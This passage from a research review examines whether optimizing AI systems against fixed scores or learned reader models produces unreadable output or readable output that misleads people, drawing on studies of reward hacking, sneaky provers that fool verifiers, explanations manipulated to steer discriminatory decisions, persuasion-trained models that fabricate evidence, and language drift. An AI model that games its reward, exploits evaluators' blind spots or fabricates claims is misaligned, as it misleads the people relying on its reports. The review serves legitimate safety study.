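Chandna and colleagues found milder problems with this setup as well. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens (words or fragments of words). They suggest the limit may have pushed the model toward denser code, but write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if such issues explained most of the effect. They did not retrain the model without the limit. Doing so would be useful for studying fixed vocabularies, because a cap on length is roughly similar to a penalty per bit. Pressure to be brief may have made the programs harder to read without making them any less likely to pass a reader's tests.

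### Rewarding correctness alone

Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. They rewarded a question-answering model only for choosing the right answer, and a programming model only for passing all of a problem's tests. Evaluators judged 160 of the original 250 problems. Correctness improved in both tasks, while approval rose slightly or fell. Any increase in false acceptance was much smaller than under the other rewards.

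On the questions, evaluators generally found the explanations unconvincing and often chose "not sure". On the programs, they became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. This is probably because the tests run the whole program, whereas the reward for answering a question depends only on the chosen letter. The argument accompanying the letter was unscored, like any commentary the reactor system might attach to its rule.

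Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tracked such commentary over a longer run. They trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for the right final number. The model became highly accurate, but its written solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Eventually the solutions reached the maximum length and accuracy dropped.

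Kirchner and colleagues showed 75 people solutions that a model had written at several stages of its training. Half the solutions were wrong. People had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. After the researchers dropped four people who did no better than chance, 15,983 judgments remained. People could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when the model had written them before the training. They were slower and less accurate on solutions written afterwards, especially for problems that the model often got wrong.

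This result partly supports using a fixed target. Training for correctness made solutions confusing without any reader in the reward to exploit, much as the hopeful claim predicts. But confusion is safe only if people reject solutions they can't follow. Kirchner and colleagues' results don't show whether they did, because overall accuracy combines wrong solutions that people accepted with right ones that they rejected. The instructions also told people who ran out of time to make their best guess, and there was no "not sure" option like the one many of Wen and colleagues' evaluators chose. An engineer who can send back an incomprehensible report is in a safer position than someone who has 45 seconds to choose between two answers.

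Neither of these correctness rewards penalized length. A length penalty would presumably have stopped the mathematics model from solving every problem several times, but it would also have rewarded leaving out steps. The experiment does not show which effect on readers would have been larger.

### A fixed medium with a reader in the target

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) reports an experiment closer to the opposite design, in which people fix what the system may say but score it with a learned model of the reader. Participants made yes-or-no judgments after seeing an AI recommendation and an explanation of it. The explanation was only a set of weights showing how strongly each feature of the case supposedly counted for or against the recommendation, so it could not add a flattering sentence or mention anything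 other than those features. In a task about predicting income, the features were a person's gender, age, education, marital status, occupation, type of work and weekly hours.

Li and Yin first recruited people to make 15 decisions each, with explanations from two standard methods called LIME and SHAP, some of them randomly altered. They used these decisions to train a small neural network that predicts what a person will decide, given the case, the recommendation and the weights. Then they froze the network and searched for the weights most likely to produce a decision of their choosing:

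$$e^* = \arg\max_{e}\ \hat{P}(\text{person decides } \hat{y} \mid x, m, e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big) = m$$

Here $x$ is the case, $m$ is the AI's recommendation (coded as 1 or −1), $\hat{y}$ is the decision the manipulator wants, and $e_i$ is the weight on feature $i$. The constraint requires the weights to add up to a number with the same sign as the recommendation, so that the explanation doesn't openly contradict it. The search began from random weights and did not use the AI that had made the recommendation, so the results could explain that AI's reasoning only by accident.

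The search was set up to push people toward discriminatory decisions. In the income task, the intended answer was "above $50,000" for men and "below" for women. In the task of predicting whether defendants would reoffend, it was "yes" for Black defendants and "no" for white ones. Two other tasks used short texts. When people judged political bias, the intended answer was "biased" for texts that leaned Democratic and "not biased" for texts that leaned Republican. When they judged toxicity, it was "toxic" if the text's target was white and "not toxic" if the target was Black.

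| Task | People used to train the model | Model's accuracy | People shown manipulated weights | People shown LIME or SHAP | Were decisions less fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 78 | 74% | 82 | 151 | Yes, in wrong "yes" answers ($p < 0.05$) |
| Reoffending | 80 | 79% | 92 | 160 | Yes, in wrong "yes" answers ($p < 0.05$) |
| Political bias | 72 | 65% | 71 | 119 | Yes, in wrong "no" answers ($p < 0.01$) |
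| Toxicity | 42 | 76% | 65 | 173 | Possibly, in wrong "yes" answers ($p < 0.1$) |

Li and Yin measured fairness by comparing how often people made each kind of mistake about the two groups. In three of the tasks, the gap between the groups was wider under manipulated weights for at least one kind of mistake. The evidence was weaker for toxicity. The effect didn't require a very accurate reader model. The evidence was strongest for political bias, where the model, trained on data from 72 people, predicted only 65% of decisions correctly.

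People showed little sign of noticing the manipulation. They rated the explanations on a five-point scale for transparency, usefulness, ease of understanding and other qualities, and in three of the tasks the manipulated weights got about the same ratings as the genuine ones. In the toxicity task, however, people trusted the AI less with manipulated weights than with LIME's. These ratings are an indirect measure of whether people noticed. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with, and they were asked whether it was useful, not whether something was wrong with it.

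Li and Yin also used the same technique to improve people's decisions. They combined people's independent judgments with the AI's recommendations to estimate which decision was most likely to be right, then searched for weights that would lead people to it. Accuracy rose in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. People again rated the explanations much as they rated genuine ones. So in the other tasks, participants made better decisions with the help of weights that had little to do with how the AI had reached its recommendation. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on how much importance the definition gives to good reasons.

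For the reactor, this is strong evidence that a restricted medium wouldn't protect engineers from a system scored on predicted approval. The weights in this experiment could take any value, so the medium was not strictly a finite vocabulary. Rounding the weights to a few levels would make it one, and the effect seems unlikely to have depended on the extra decimal places.

A fixed list limits a model even less if nothing enforces it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a courtroom game built from 1,221 historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small language model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence to argue from. After each of three rounds, a larger model playing the juror stated how likely it was to convict. The reward was the change in that likelihood, plus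 a small bonus for correct formatting.

Training made the prosecutors more persuasive against a juror who began at 10%. One raised its average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 and another from 0.37 to 0.86, out of a possible 0.90. They also learned to invent more evidence. Before training, a prosecutor made about one claim per game that had no basis in the list, and after 100 training steps it made more than six. They did this less with a juror who began at 50%, where 73% of games contained false information by the end, compared with nearly all games with the 10% juror. The prosecutors were supposed to stick to the list, but they wrote their speeches in free text and nothing blocked claims that went beyond it.

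The reward favored some good arguments as well as bad ones. Across 8,800 games, Wei and colleagues measured which of 42 persuasion strategies were associated with larger shifts in belief, after adjusting for how strong each case was. Misrepresentation, pressure on the juror to change its belief, and false information had some of the strongest associations, but so did logical appeals. The score rewarded whatever moved the juror, and inventing evidence was probably easier than making a better argument.

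It is harder to say what this means for people, because the juror was a language model and may have believed claims that a human juror would have rejected. The fabricated claims also became more blatant as training went on. When the researchers asked the models directly, outside the game, whether claims were true, those from later in training were easier to recognize as false. The same language model that played the juror also counted the fabricated claims. When asked to audit the speeches, it flagged the kind of statements that had raised its probability of conviction when it was the juror. This kind of weakness may therefore depend as much on the reader's task as on the reader.

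Wei and colleagues also tried to train the models not to use bad strategies, and their results suggest that the target mattered more than what the prosecutor knew. Teaching the models to recognize fabricated claims with nearly perfect accuracy hardly changed the number of bad strategies per game. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for every bad strategy cut the number by more than half, but the models became less persuasive, and distortions of the facts were harder to remove than bullying.

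### Matching blind spots

Across these experiments, whether the score was learned or fixed poorly predicted whether people were fooled. A better predictor may be whether the target fails to penalize the same faults that readers overlook.

Suppose a search turns up 100 wrong rules for the reactor, and the engineers would accept 30 of them. The target gives a high score to 40 of the 100, and only those reach the engineers. If the target's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, they will accept 30% of the 40, or 12 rules, and the false acceptance rate will be the same as without any selection. If the target and the engineers tend to miss the same faults, perhaps 24 of the 40 are rules that the engineers would accept, and the rate doubles to 60%. If they tend to miss different faults, the number might be 4, and the rate drops to 10%. In general, for wrong outputs $W$, where $T$ means that the target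 gives a high score and $H$ means that a human accepts,

$$\frac{P(H \mid T, W)}{P(H \mid W)} = \frac{P(T \mid H, W)}{P(T \mid W)}$$

The left side is the factor by which selection raises the false acceptance rate. The right side is how much likelier the target is to pass a wrong output that fools people than a wrong output in general. The formula has no term for where the target came from. A neural network trained on verdicts, a rule copied from a pilot study and a test that somebody chose for convenience all do the same damage if they overlap equally with human error. (Training also produces outputs that the original system would hardly ever have written, so the formula describes only the part of optimization that works like a filter.)

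This fits the programming results well. The two-test reward missed faults that show up only on complicated inputs, and so did the evaluators. With the full set of tests, fewer faults remained for the evaluators to miss. Li and Yin trained their network on human decisions, so the overlap was deliberate.

The overlap can also arise when nobody has recorded any human reactions. In their main experiment, Kirchner and colleagues trained a small language model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, using answer keys rather than people's verdicts. They then trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The helpful role earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, they trained a fresh verifier on examples that included the latest sneaky solutions.

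The sneaky solutions show what the verifier was missing. In an early one, the prover worked out how long a student spent on the last of three exams. It added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. In a later one, it calculated how much paint two friends needed. Its only error was dividing 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the friends bought four gallons instead of three. People also found solutions from later rounds harder to judge. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that what fooled a small language model trained on answer keys also tended to fool people in a hurry. But this result comes from a pilot study with only ten participants, who judged the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have distorted it.

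The helpful solutions suggest that including a reader in the target isn't always a threat. In the larger study, 75 people judged these solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they could check them about as well as the untrained model's solutions, and many more of the helpful solutions were correct. The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The answer key probably kept the reader from doing harm, because the helpful prover was rewarded for a convincing solution only if it was also correct. When the researchers rewarded convincingness alone, the prover eventually learned to convince the verifier with wrong answers. People's accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds of this training, but the data came from the same flawed pilot.

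The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but with one that had a ten-thousandth, the prover wrote rambling text. Asked for the age of a girl's father, it wrote at length about "useful notations" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. A verifier that weak has blind spots that people don't share, and a prover that exploits them writes nonsense. (Wen and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a model trained to maximize word overlap with reference summaries wrote barely readable summaries.) Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused the rambling, and they report no human judgments of these solutions.

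The blind-spot explanation has not had a clean test, because the targets that matched readers best were also the least accurate. Two simple tests resemble a human evaluator more than 34 tests do, but they also check less. Researchers could separate these effects by repeating the programming experiment with two tests that evaluators rarely think of but that catch about as many faults as the original two. If the false acceptance rate rose as much as before, the cause would be weak checking in general, whereas if it stayed near 30%, the cause would be that the original tests check programs in the same way as evaluators.

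For a fixed vocabulary, the domain check $C$ may be a more worrying part of the target than the bit count. The engineers who decided to simulate the reactor only at concentrations from 0.1 to 0.9 presumably had those conditions in mind, and they will probably have the same ones in mind when they look over a report and try a few values by hand. In that case, a rule that fails at 0.95 will pass both the simulation and the engineers' spot checks. Such a report would be misleading without being manipulative. It is harder to say whether the programming experiment involves manipulation, since Wen and colleagues chose the two tests because the tests predicted what evaluators would accept. Someone who picks a simulation range because engineers liked past reports that passed it would be doing the same thing, and the formula for $T_{\text{fixed}}$ would not change.

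## Does over-optimizing a fixed measure produce only unreadable output?

The second half of the hopeful claim is that readers will recognize failures under a fixed measure. The unit-test experiment counts against this, since evaluators accepted more wrong programs after training, but Wen and colleagues had chosen those tests to imitate the evaluators. Most fixed measures match human judgment less closely, and training on some of them has produced obviously bad text.

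### A summarizer trained on word overlap

ROUGE is a family of scores that count the overlap between a machine's summary and one that a person wrote for the same article. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both summaries in the same order.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained summarizers on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. An imitation version learned to predict each next word of the human summaries. A ROUGE version started from there and then learned by trial and error to maximize ROUGE-L. A mixed version minimized a weighted sum of the two losses,

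$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{ROUGE}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{imitation}}$$

with $\gamma = 0.9984$. The weight looks lopsided because the two losses differ greatly in size.

Paulus and colleagues had people rate summaries of 100 randomly chosen test articles. Raters saw each article beside the human summary and the machine summaries, without knowing which was which. Five raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

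| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L alone | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ROUGE version had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the least readable summaries. Their usual fault was a string of short, broken-off sentences near the end. For example, its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button missing the Bahrain Grand Prix trails off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation version's summary of the same article scored 41.58.

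This is good evidence that over-optimizing produces unreadable output. But the same summary also states, in plain English, that Button finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Button never started the race, and Lewis Hamilton beat Rosberg. A count of shared words can't detect the error because the summary contains all the right names. The garbled text at the end protects readers, since it would make most people distrust the rest.

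Adding imitation back removed the unreadable output and raised readability to 7.04. It also reintroduced readers' influence indirectly, because the people who wrote the original summaries wrote them for other people. A system that copies their style also copies choices they made with readers in mind. Imitation rewards the system for sounding like a person, though it isn't strictly a learned reader model because nobody recorded readers' reactions.

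It doesn't reward the system for factual accuracy. The mixed version's summary of the Button article says that "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is also false, and this time the surrounding text gives the reader no sign of the error. One example can't show that the mixed version misled people more often, and raters gave it the best relevance score. Still, the repair improved the prose, and the factual errors needed a separate fix.

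Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, protected fluency in another way. One network chose sentences from the article and another rewrote each of them more briefly. They used the ROUGE reward to train only the chooser. They trained the rewriter on human summaries, which also guided the wording in the mixed version. They then froze the rewriter, so optimizing for ROUGE could not damage its grammar. They report that the prose stayed as fluent as a conventional model's.

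The same thing happens with code. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to fix bugs in programs from coding competitions. When rewarded only for passing the tests, the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. The researchers then added a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell human fixes from the model's, and multiplied the test reward by the discriminator's estimate that a person had written the fix. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with tests alone, and the edits shrank to roughly the size of human ones. Training with the discriminator alone produced small edits but did not improve accuracy.

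A complete code rewrite that passes every test isn't gibberish, but a programmer has to check all of it instead of a few changed lines. Damani and colleagues measured the size of the edits but didn't ask programmers to review them, so it is unclear whether people would reject such a rewrite or approve it without checking it closely.

### Formulas for readable prose

Designers could respond by putting readability into the fixed measure, and people have had formulas for this since the first half of the twentieth century. Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall published one of the best known in 1948. It relies on a list of about 3,000 words that most American fourth-graders knew. If $p$ is the percentage of words in a text that are not on the list, and $s$ is the average number of words per sentence, the score is

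$$G = 0.1579\,p + 0.0496\,s + 3.6365$$

and $G$ is roughly the school grade a reader needs to have reached. The list is a fixed vocabulary in the sense used for the reactor, except that other words are allowed at a price.

A reactor report scores about 6.2 if 10% of its words are not on the list and its sentences average 20 words. Splitting every sentence in half lowers the score to 5.7, and then replacing half of the unlisted words with listed ones lowers it to 4.9. A search algorithm could make both changes without using any knowledge of reactors.

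Splitting "The alarm sounded because the pump stopped" into "The alarm sounded. The pump stopped." lowers the average sentence length from seven words to three, and the score by 0.2. The split version is easy to read and contains nothing false, but a reader could well conclude that the alarm system shut down the pump, which reverses cause and effect.

Davison and Kantor (1982), in *On the Failure of Readability Formulas to Define Readable Texts*, found that when editors split long sentences in passages adapted for schoolchildren, they removed connecting words and left readers to work out how the ideas were related. The study closely compared a few adapted texts with their originals but did not test comprehension. Duffy and Kabance (1982), in *Testing a Readable Writing Approach to Text Revision*, did test it. They found little practical benefit from simplifying words and sentences, even when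 this lowered a text's grade on the readability formula by several levels.

This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. In ordinary writing, short sentences tend to go with easy material, so a readability formula based on sentence length predicts difficulty fairly well. Shortening the sentences of a hard text changes the prediction but leaves the material as hard as before. The edited text also looks more readable than it did, contrary to the hopeful claim that over-optimizing produces only unreadable output.

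Optimizing harder for surface features does eventually produce nonsense. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, worked with students on the BABEL Generator, a program that turns a few keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. Several commercial essay-grading programs gave its essays high marks, though a human reader would notice the problem within a sentence or two. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Perelman argues that such programs grade by counting features that stand in for good writing, and that anyone can add these features to an incoherent paper.

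However, automated graders are imperfect evidence about fixed measures, because their developers generally choose the features by hand but fit the weights to marks from human graders. This makes automated graders closer to a frozen model of a reader, and people still found the output optimized for them absurd.

### Old words in new senses

A fixed vocabulary limits which words a system may use, but not what it uses them for. Researchers call gradual departure from ordinary usage "language drift" and have studied it mostly in pairs of programs that have to cooperate.

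Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, connected two translation programs. The first turned French into English, and the second turned that English into German. Each had already learned its step from human translations. Lee and colleagues then trained them together, rewarding the first program according to the probability the second assigned to the correct German sentence. No score depended on the quality of the intermediate English.

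They measured both ends with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. In some runs they also rewarded the English for fluency, as scored by a language model trained on Wikipedia articles. In others they added a reward for matching a photograph of the scene.

| Training | English, against a human translation | German, against a human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
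| Success at German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Plus fluency | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Plus fluency and photographs | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Without the extra rewards, the German improved but the English deteriorated badly. Much of the damage was obvious, such as "table" repeated six times in a row. A stranger error was that one trained program wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 sentences where the human translation had "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. The new meaning had developed between the two programs, and the second one correctly translated "punk" as *Kind*, the German for child.

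Rewarding fluency improved the form of the English much more than its sense. In an invented example from Lee and colleagues, a program that has to convey "two elephants and one lion" could send "democracy is a political system" and pass any check that the message is English. In the experiment, a language model scored messages trained for fluency alone as slightly more natural than those trained with photographs as well, but the fluency-only messages were further from what a human translator had written. Lee and colleagues still found a few words with swapped meanings when they rewarded only fluency, but saw none once the photographs were part of the reward.

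A small calculation shows why words can flip. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) analyzes a signaling game in which one agent sees one of two situations and sends one of two messages, and another agent chooses between two actions. Both get a reward if the action suits the situation. In a symmetrical version, suppose the sender uses the messages in their ordinary sense with probability $a$, and the receiver takes them in their ordinary sense with probability $b$. They succeed if both follow ordinary usage or if both reverse it:

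$$P(\text{success}) = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Reversed meanings work as well as ordinary ones if both agents use them. Raising $a$ changes the chance of success at the rate $2b - 1$, and raising $b$ changes it at the rate $2a - 1$. If training follows these gradients, $a + b - 1$ changes at a rate of twice its own value, so it moves further from zero. When $a + b$ starts below 1, both agents end up with the reversed meanings. For example, a receiver that starts out reading the messages correctly 60% of the time will end up reading them in reverse if the sender starts out using the ordinary meanings 30% of the time. The paper derives the same threshold.

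The messages in the translation experiment often looked broken, which would have made a human reader suspicious. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) removed this warning sign in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. Their speaker saw two cartoon scenes and had to help a listener pick out one of them. In one version, the speaker could only choose from up to five captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. The researchers then varied how much of the speaker and listener they trained together.

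| Parts trained on the shared reward | Machine listener's success | Human listeners' success |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of caption | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Choice of caption and speaker's vision | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Choice of caption and both agents' vision | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The more the speaker and the machine listener could adapt to each other, the better the machine listener did and the worse people did. In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People had to guess, but the machine listener picked the right one. The caption had acquired a private meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or just that the picture was darker. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift, to distinguish it from broken grammar and from words that don't fit the picture. They think it is the hardest kind of drift to detect automatically, because doing so requires knowing how a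 person would interpret the message.

Four points is a small loss for human listeners, and those who picked wrongly at least had a picture in front of them. But this is the clearest case of people misreading human-written text that looks ordinary.

It doesn't transfer directly to the reactor, because drift in these experiments needed a partner that learned. A simulator doesn't learn. If a rule mentions temperature, the simulator looks up its own temperature variable, and no amount of searching will make it look up something else. The executed part of a report is therefore safe from this process. Engineers can still misread it if, for example, "temperature" means the average over the whole vessel in the simulation and the reading from a single sensor in the plant. That mismatch would be there from the first day, though, and optimization would not have created it. (A search could still exploit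 it, if rules that depend on the average happen to score well.)

Keeping the listener fixed doesn't guarantee that people will understand the messages either. Lazaridou and colleagues also trained speakers with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions. One speaker succeeded 88% of the time with that listener and 87% with people, but another succeeded 80% of the time with the listener and only 68% with people.

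### Labels that carry more than their names

Drift becomes a problem for a fixed vocabulary when the system has to estimate what the words name. Suppose the plant has no sensor for fouling, the layer of deposits that builds up on cooling surfaces. The engineers add "fouling" to the vocabulary, have a neural network estimate it from other readings, and let the rule use the estimate. The simulator then no longer determines what "fouling" refers to.

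Machine-learning researchers build systems like this, called concept bottleneck models. A network first scores an input on concepts that people have chosen, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then makes its prediction from those scores alone. People can read the scores as an explanation. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested how much information the scores contain beyond the chosen concepts.

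In one test, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a system to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always no and the concepts couldn't help. A system that relied on them should have been right 50% of the time, but this one was right 69% of the time.

The extra information was in the exact values of the concept scores. A digit that the network scores as 3% likely to be a four looks slightly more like a four than one it scores as 1% likely. That difference depends on the digit's shape, which carries some information about whether the digit is odd. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the network to produce these scores before they introduced the odd-or-even task, so nothing had rewarded it for hiding information in them.

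Leaving a word out of the vocabulary makes the problem worse. In another test, the correct answer depended on three independent yes-or-no facts, but the vocabulary covered only two. The measure was the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Using the true values of the two named facts gave 0.875. A system trained on the whole task at once reached 0.999 because it had encoded information about the missing fact in the scores for the other two. In the reactor example, the "fouling" score would also track some impurity the engineers never named, and they would read it as fouling and perhaps order a cleaning.

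This kind of misreading is hard to catch from the scores themselves. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that accurate concept scores can still leak, and that leakage doesn't hurt the system's performance. The paper's test trains one simple predictor on the true concept labels and another on the system's scores. If the scores predict the answer better than the true labels do, they must contain extra information. The engineers could run this test only if somebody had opened the reactor often enough to measure the real fouling.

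Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that researchers have been too quick to treat all leakage as a fault. Real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses only an incomplete vocabulary performs badly. In a bird-identification task, a strict model limited to 22 named concepts was right 48% of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed values was right 73% of the time, and its concept scores were almost as accurate. It also used the named concepts in much the same way. On average, 4.31 of its five most important inputs for a species were also among the strict model's top five.

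Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign only if the leftover information stays separable from the part of the score that represents the concept. This suggests that when a rule needs information the vocabulary can't express, a report could put it in a slot explicitly marked as unnamed. Engineers wouldn't understand what the slot contained, but they would know that they didn't, which is better than trusting a number called "fouling" that also carries other information.

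### Reasoning text after training on outcomes

Fixed targets are currently used most in training reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers reward the final answer if a program can verify it, and usually leave the steps unscored. Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that people struggle to check solutions written by models trained with such a reward. Researchers have since studied how far the text can drift and when it does.

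Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that rewarding only the answer puts no upper limit on drift, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed set of written solutions does. They define the drift of a model $\pi$ as its average distance from the way people write:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

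Here $x$ is a problem, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It becomes very large when the model almost never writes things that people often write.

Under that definition, a model that gave the same lucid solution every time would count as having drifted a long way, because people solve problems in many different ways and make mistakes. So the proof shows only that nothing in the reward prevents reasoning from becoming unreadable, not that it will. Another of Sullivan and Koller's theorems, which states that any cap on drift also caps the achievable reward, has a similar limit. They acknowledge that the required drift could be entirely in the answers. On a problem that people usually get wrong, a model has to depart from what people write in order to be right.

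They trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, either by imitation or by rewarding correct answers, with five runs of each. They cut the reasoning off at various points and had three other language models guess the answer the model would give, without seeing the question. For two of the trained models, rewarding answers made the reasoning harder to follow than imitation did. There was almost no difference for the third, which could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop writing after it had answered. Reasoning seems to become harder to follow when a model learns to do something new.

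The two models that drifted also did so differently from run to run. Copies trained the same way from the same starting point followed each other's reasoning less well than copies trained by imitation did. If the same holds for people, an engineer who learned to read one system's peculiar style might have to start again with the next version.

Some of the drift occurred in prose that read normally. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, a trained model working through a problem about the price of grooming a dog wrote about the "cost of the dog." Only someone who compared the phrase with the problem would notice that it had taken on another meaning.

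Longer reasoning can be more useful to a weaker model than shorter reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and gave weaker models progressively longer portions of each, to see how much the reasoning helped them reach the right answer. The most accurate model ranked 11th of 12 on this measure, though the model that ranked first was also among the most accurate. The model with the shortest reasoning, at an average of 686 tokens, ranked seventh, and one that used 5,716 ranked second. Very short reasoning apparently leaves out steps that a weaker reader needs.

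The readers in both studies were small language models, which may struggle with text that people find easy, and vice versa. Roytburg and colleagues also used only reasoning that had led to a correct answer, so their ranking measures how much the reasoning helped readers but not how often it misled them. Even so, this evidence is a warning about the 6-bit penalty for each step in $T_{\text{fixed}}$, because the penalty doesn't reduce the number of steps a reader needs.

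### Learned rewards produce gibberish too

Optimizing against a learned measure can also produce unreadable output, so such output isn't a useful sign that a system hasn't been manipulating its readers. Sullivan and Koller mention a 2022 study in which a language model, rewarded by a neural network trained to recognize positive sentiment, learned to repeat one token over and over. The sentiment network had learned from human language and had never had to judge output like that.

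Reward models trained on people's preferences fail similarly. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) optimized summarizers against such a model to varying degrees. Light optimization produced summaries that people preferred. With heavy optimization, the predicted preference kept rising while people's actual preference fell, and the summaries turned into garbled, slangy run-on sentences.

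*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the shape of this decline. Collecting enough human verdicts would have been too expensive, so the study used a large reward model as a stand-in for people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. In one method of optimization, the system writes $n$ answers and keeps the one that a small model scores highest. If $d$ is the square root of the distance ($D_{\mathrm{KL}}$) between the selected answers and the system's usual ones, the large model's score follows

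$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small model. The score rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, and then falls, even as the small model's own score continues to climb. Bigger reward models put off the decline. With a neural network standing in for people, however, the curve can't distinguish answers that would have baffled a person from answers that would have fooled one.

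In practice, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the system close to a model trained on human text, and they stop optimizing before the output becomes unreadable. Like the imitation term in Paulus and colleagues' mixed version and the fluency reward in Lee and colleagues' translation chain, this penalty keeps the text sounding human but doesn't check that a person will understand it correctly. A designer who adds one of these terms to fix gibberish therefore removes the symptom that would have made people stop reading.

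Systems trained on human preferences nearly always have a fluency penalty, while early systems trained on overlap scores often did not. This is probably why people associate gibberish with fixed measures and fluent deception with learned ones. With the same penalty and amount of optimization, the two targets might produce equally readable outputs. Those outputs would still contain different errors, for the reasons given earlier about matching blind spots.

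### Three ways to go wrong

Over-optimized output can be unreadable, visibly wrong, or readable but misread. The target influences which happens, but so do other parts of the design and the reader's situation.

| Outcome | Conditions that favor it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | The score ignores wording or counts surface features, and nothing holds the text close to human writing | Summaries trained on ROUGE alone; one token repeated under a learned sentiment score |
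| Visibly wrong | The text stays readable, and readers can cheaply check the part that is wrong | "Punk" for "child", for someone who can see the photograph; programs that fail the first test a person tries |
| Readable but misread | The text keeps ordinary words, nothing ties them to what people mean by them, and readers can't see what the words refer to | "Mike has a hat"; concept scores that track something unnamed; sentences split to satisfy a formula |

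Whether a reader notices an error depends as much on the reader as on the text. The claim about Jenson Button would have been obviously wrong to someone who had watched the Bahrain Grand Prix, but not to someone who wanted the summary because they had missed the race. People usually ask for reports on things they can't easily check themselves, so they are less likely to notice such errors.

A bare formula for the reactor, scored by $T_{\text{fixed}}$, will mostly fail by being unreadable, or by being wrong in conditions that the engineers may not try. Misreading becomes more likely once they ask for a more readable version that names intermediate quantities and explains each in a sentence. They could guard against it by using the comparison that exposed pragmatic drift. Engineers would read the report, predict what coolant flow the rule will set for a few dozen new readings, and compare their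 predictions with what the rule does. Engineers who find the report baffling will decline to predict, while those who have misread it will predict confidently and be wrong, so the comparison can reveal misreading without anyone having to judge how the report sounds.

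## Can short, simple reports mislead without any model of the reader?

People may believe a report too readily because it is short and plain, a problem that garbled or drifting text does not have. If so, optimizing a target that rewards brevity will raise readers' trust by accident, even though nothing in $C - \lambda L_V$ refers to a reader.

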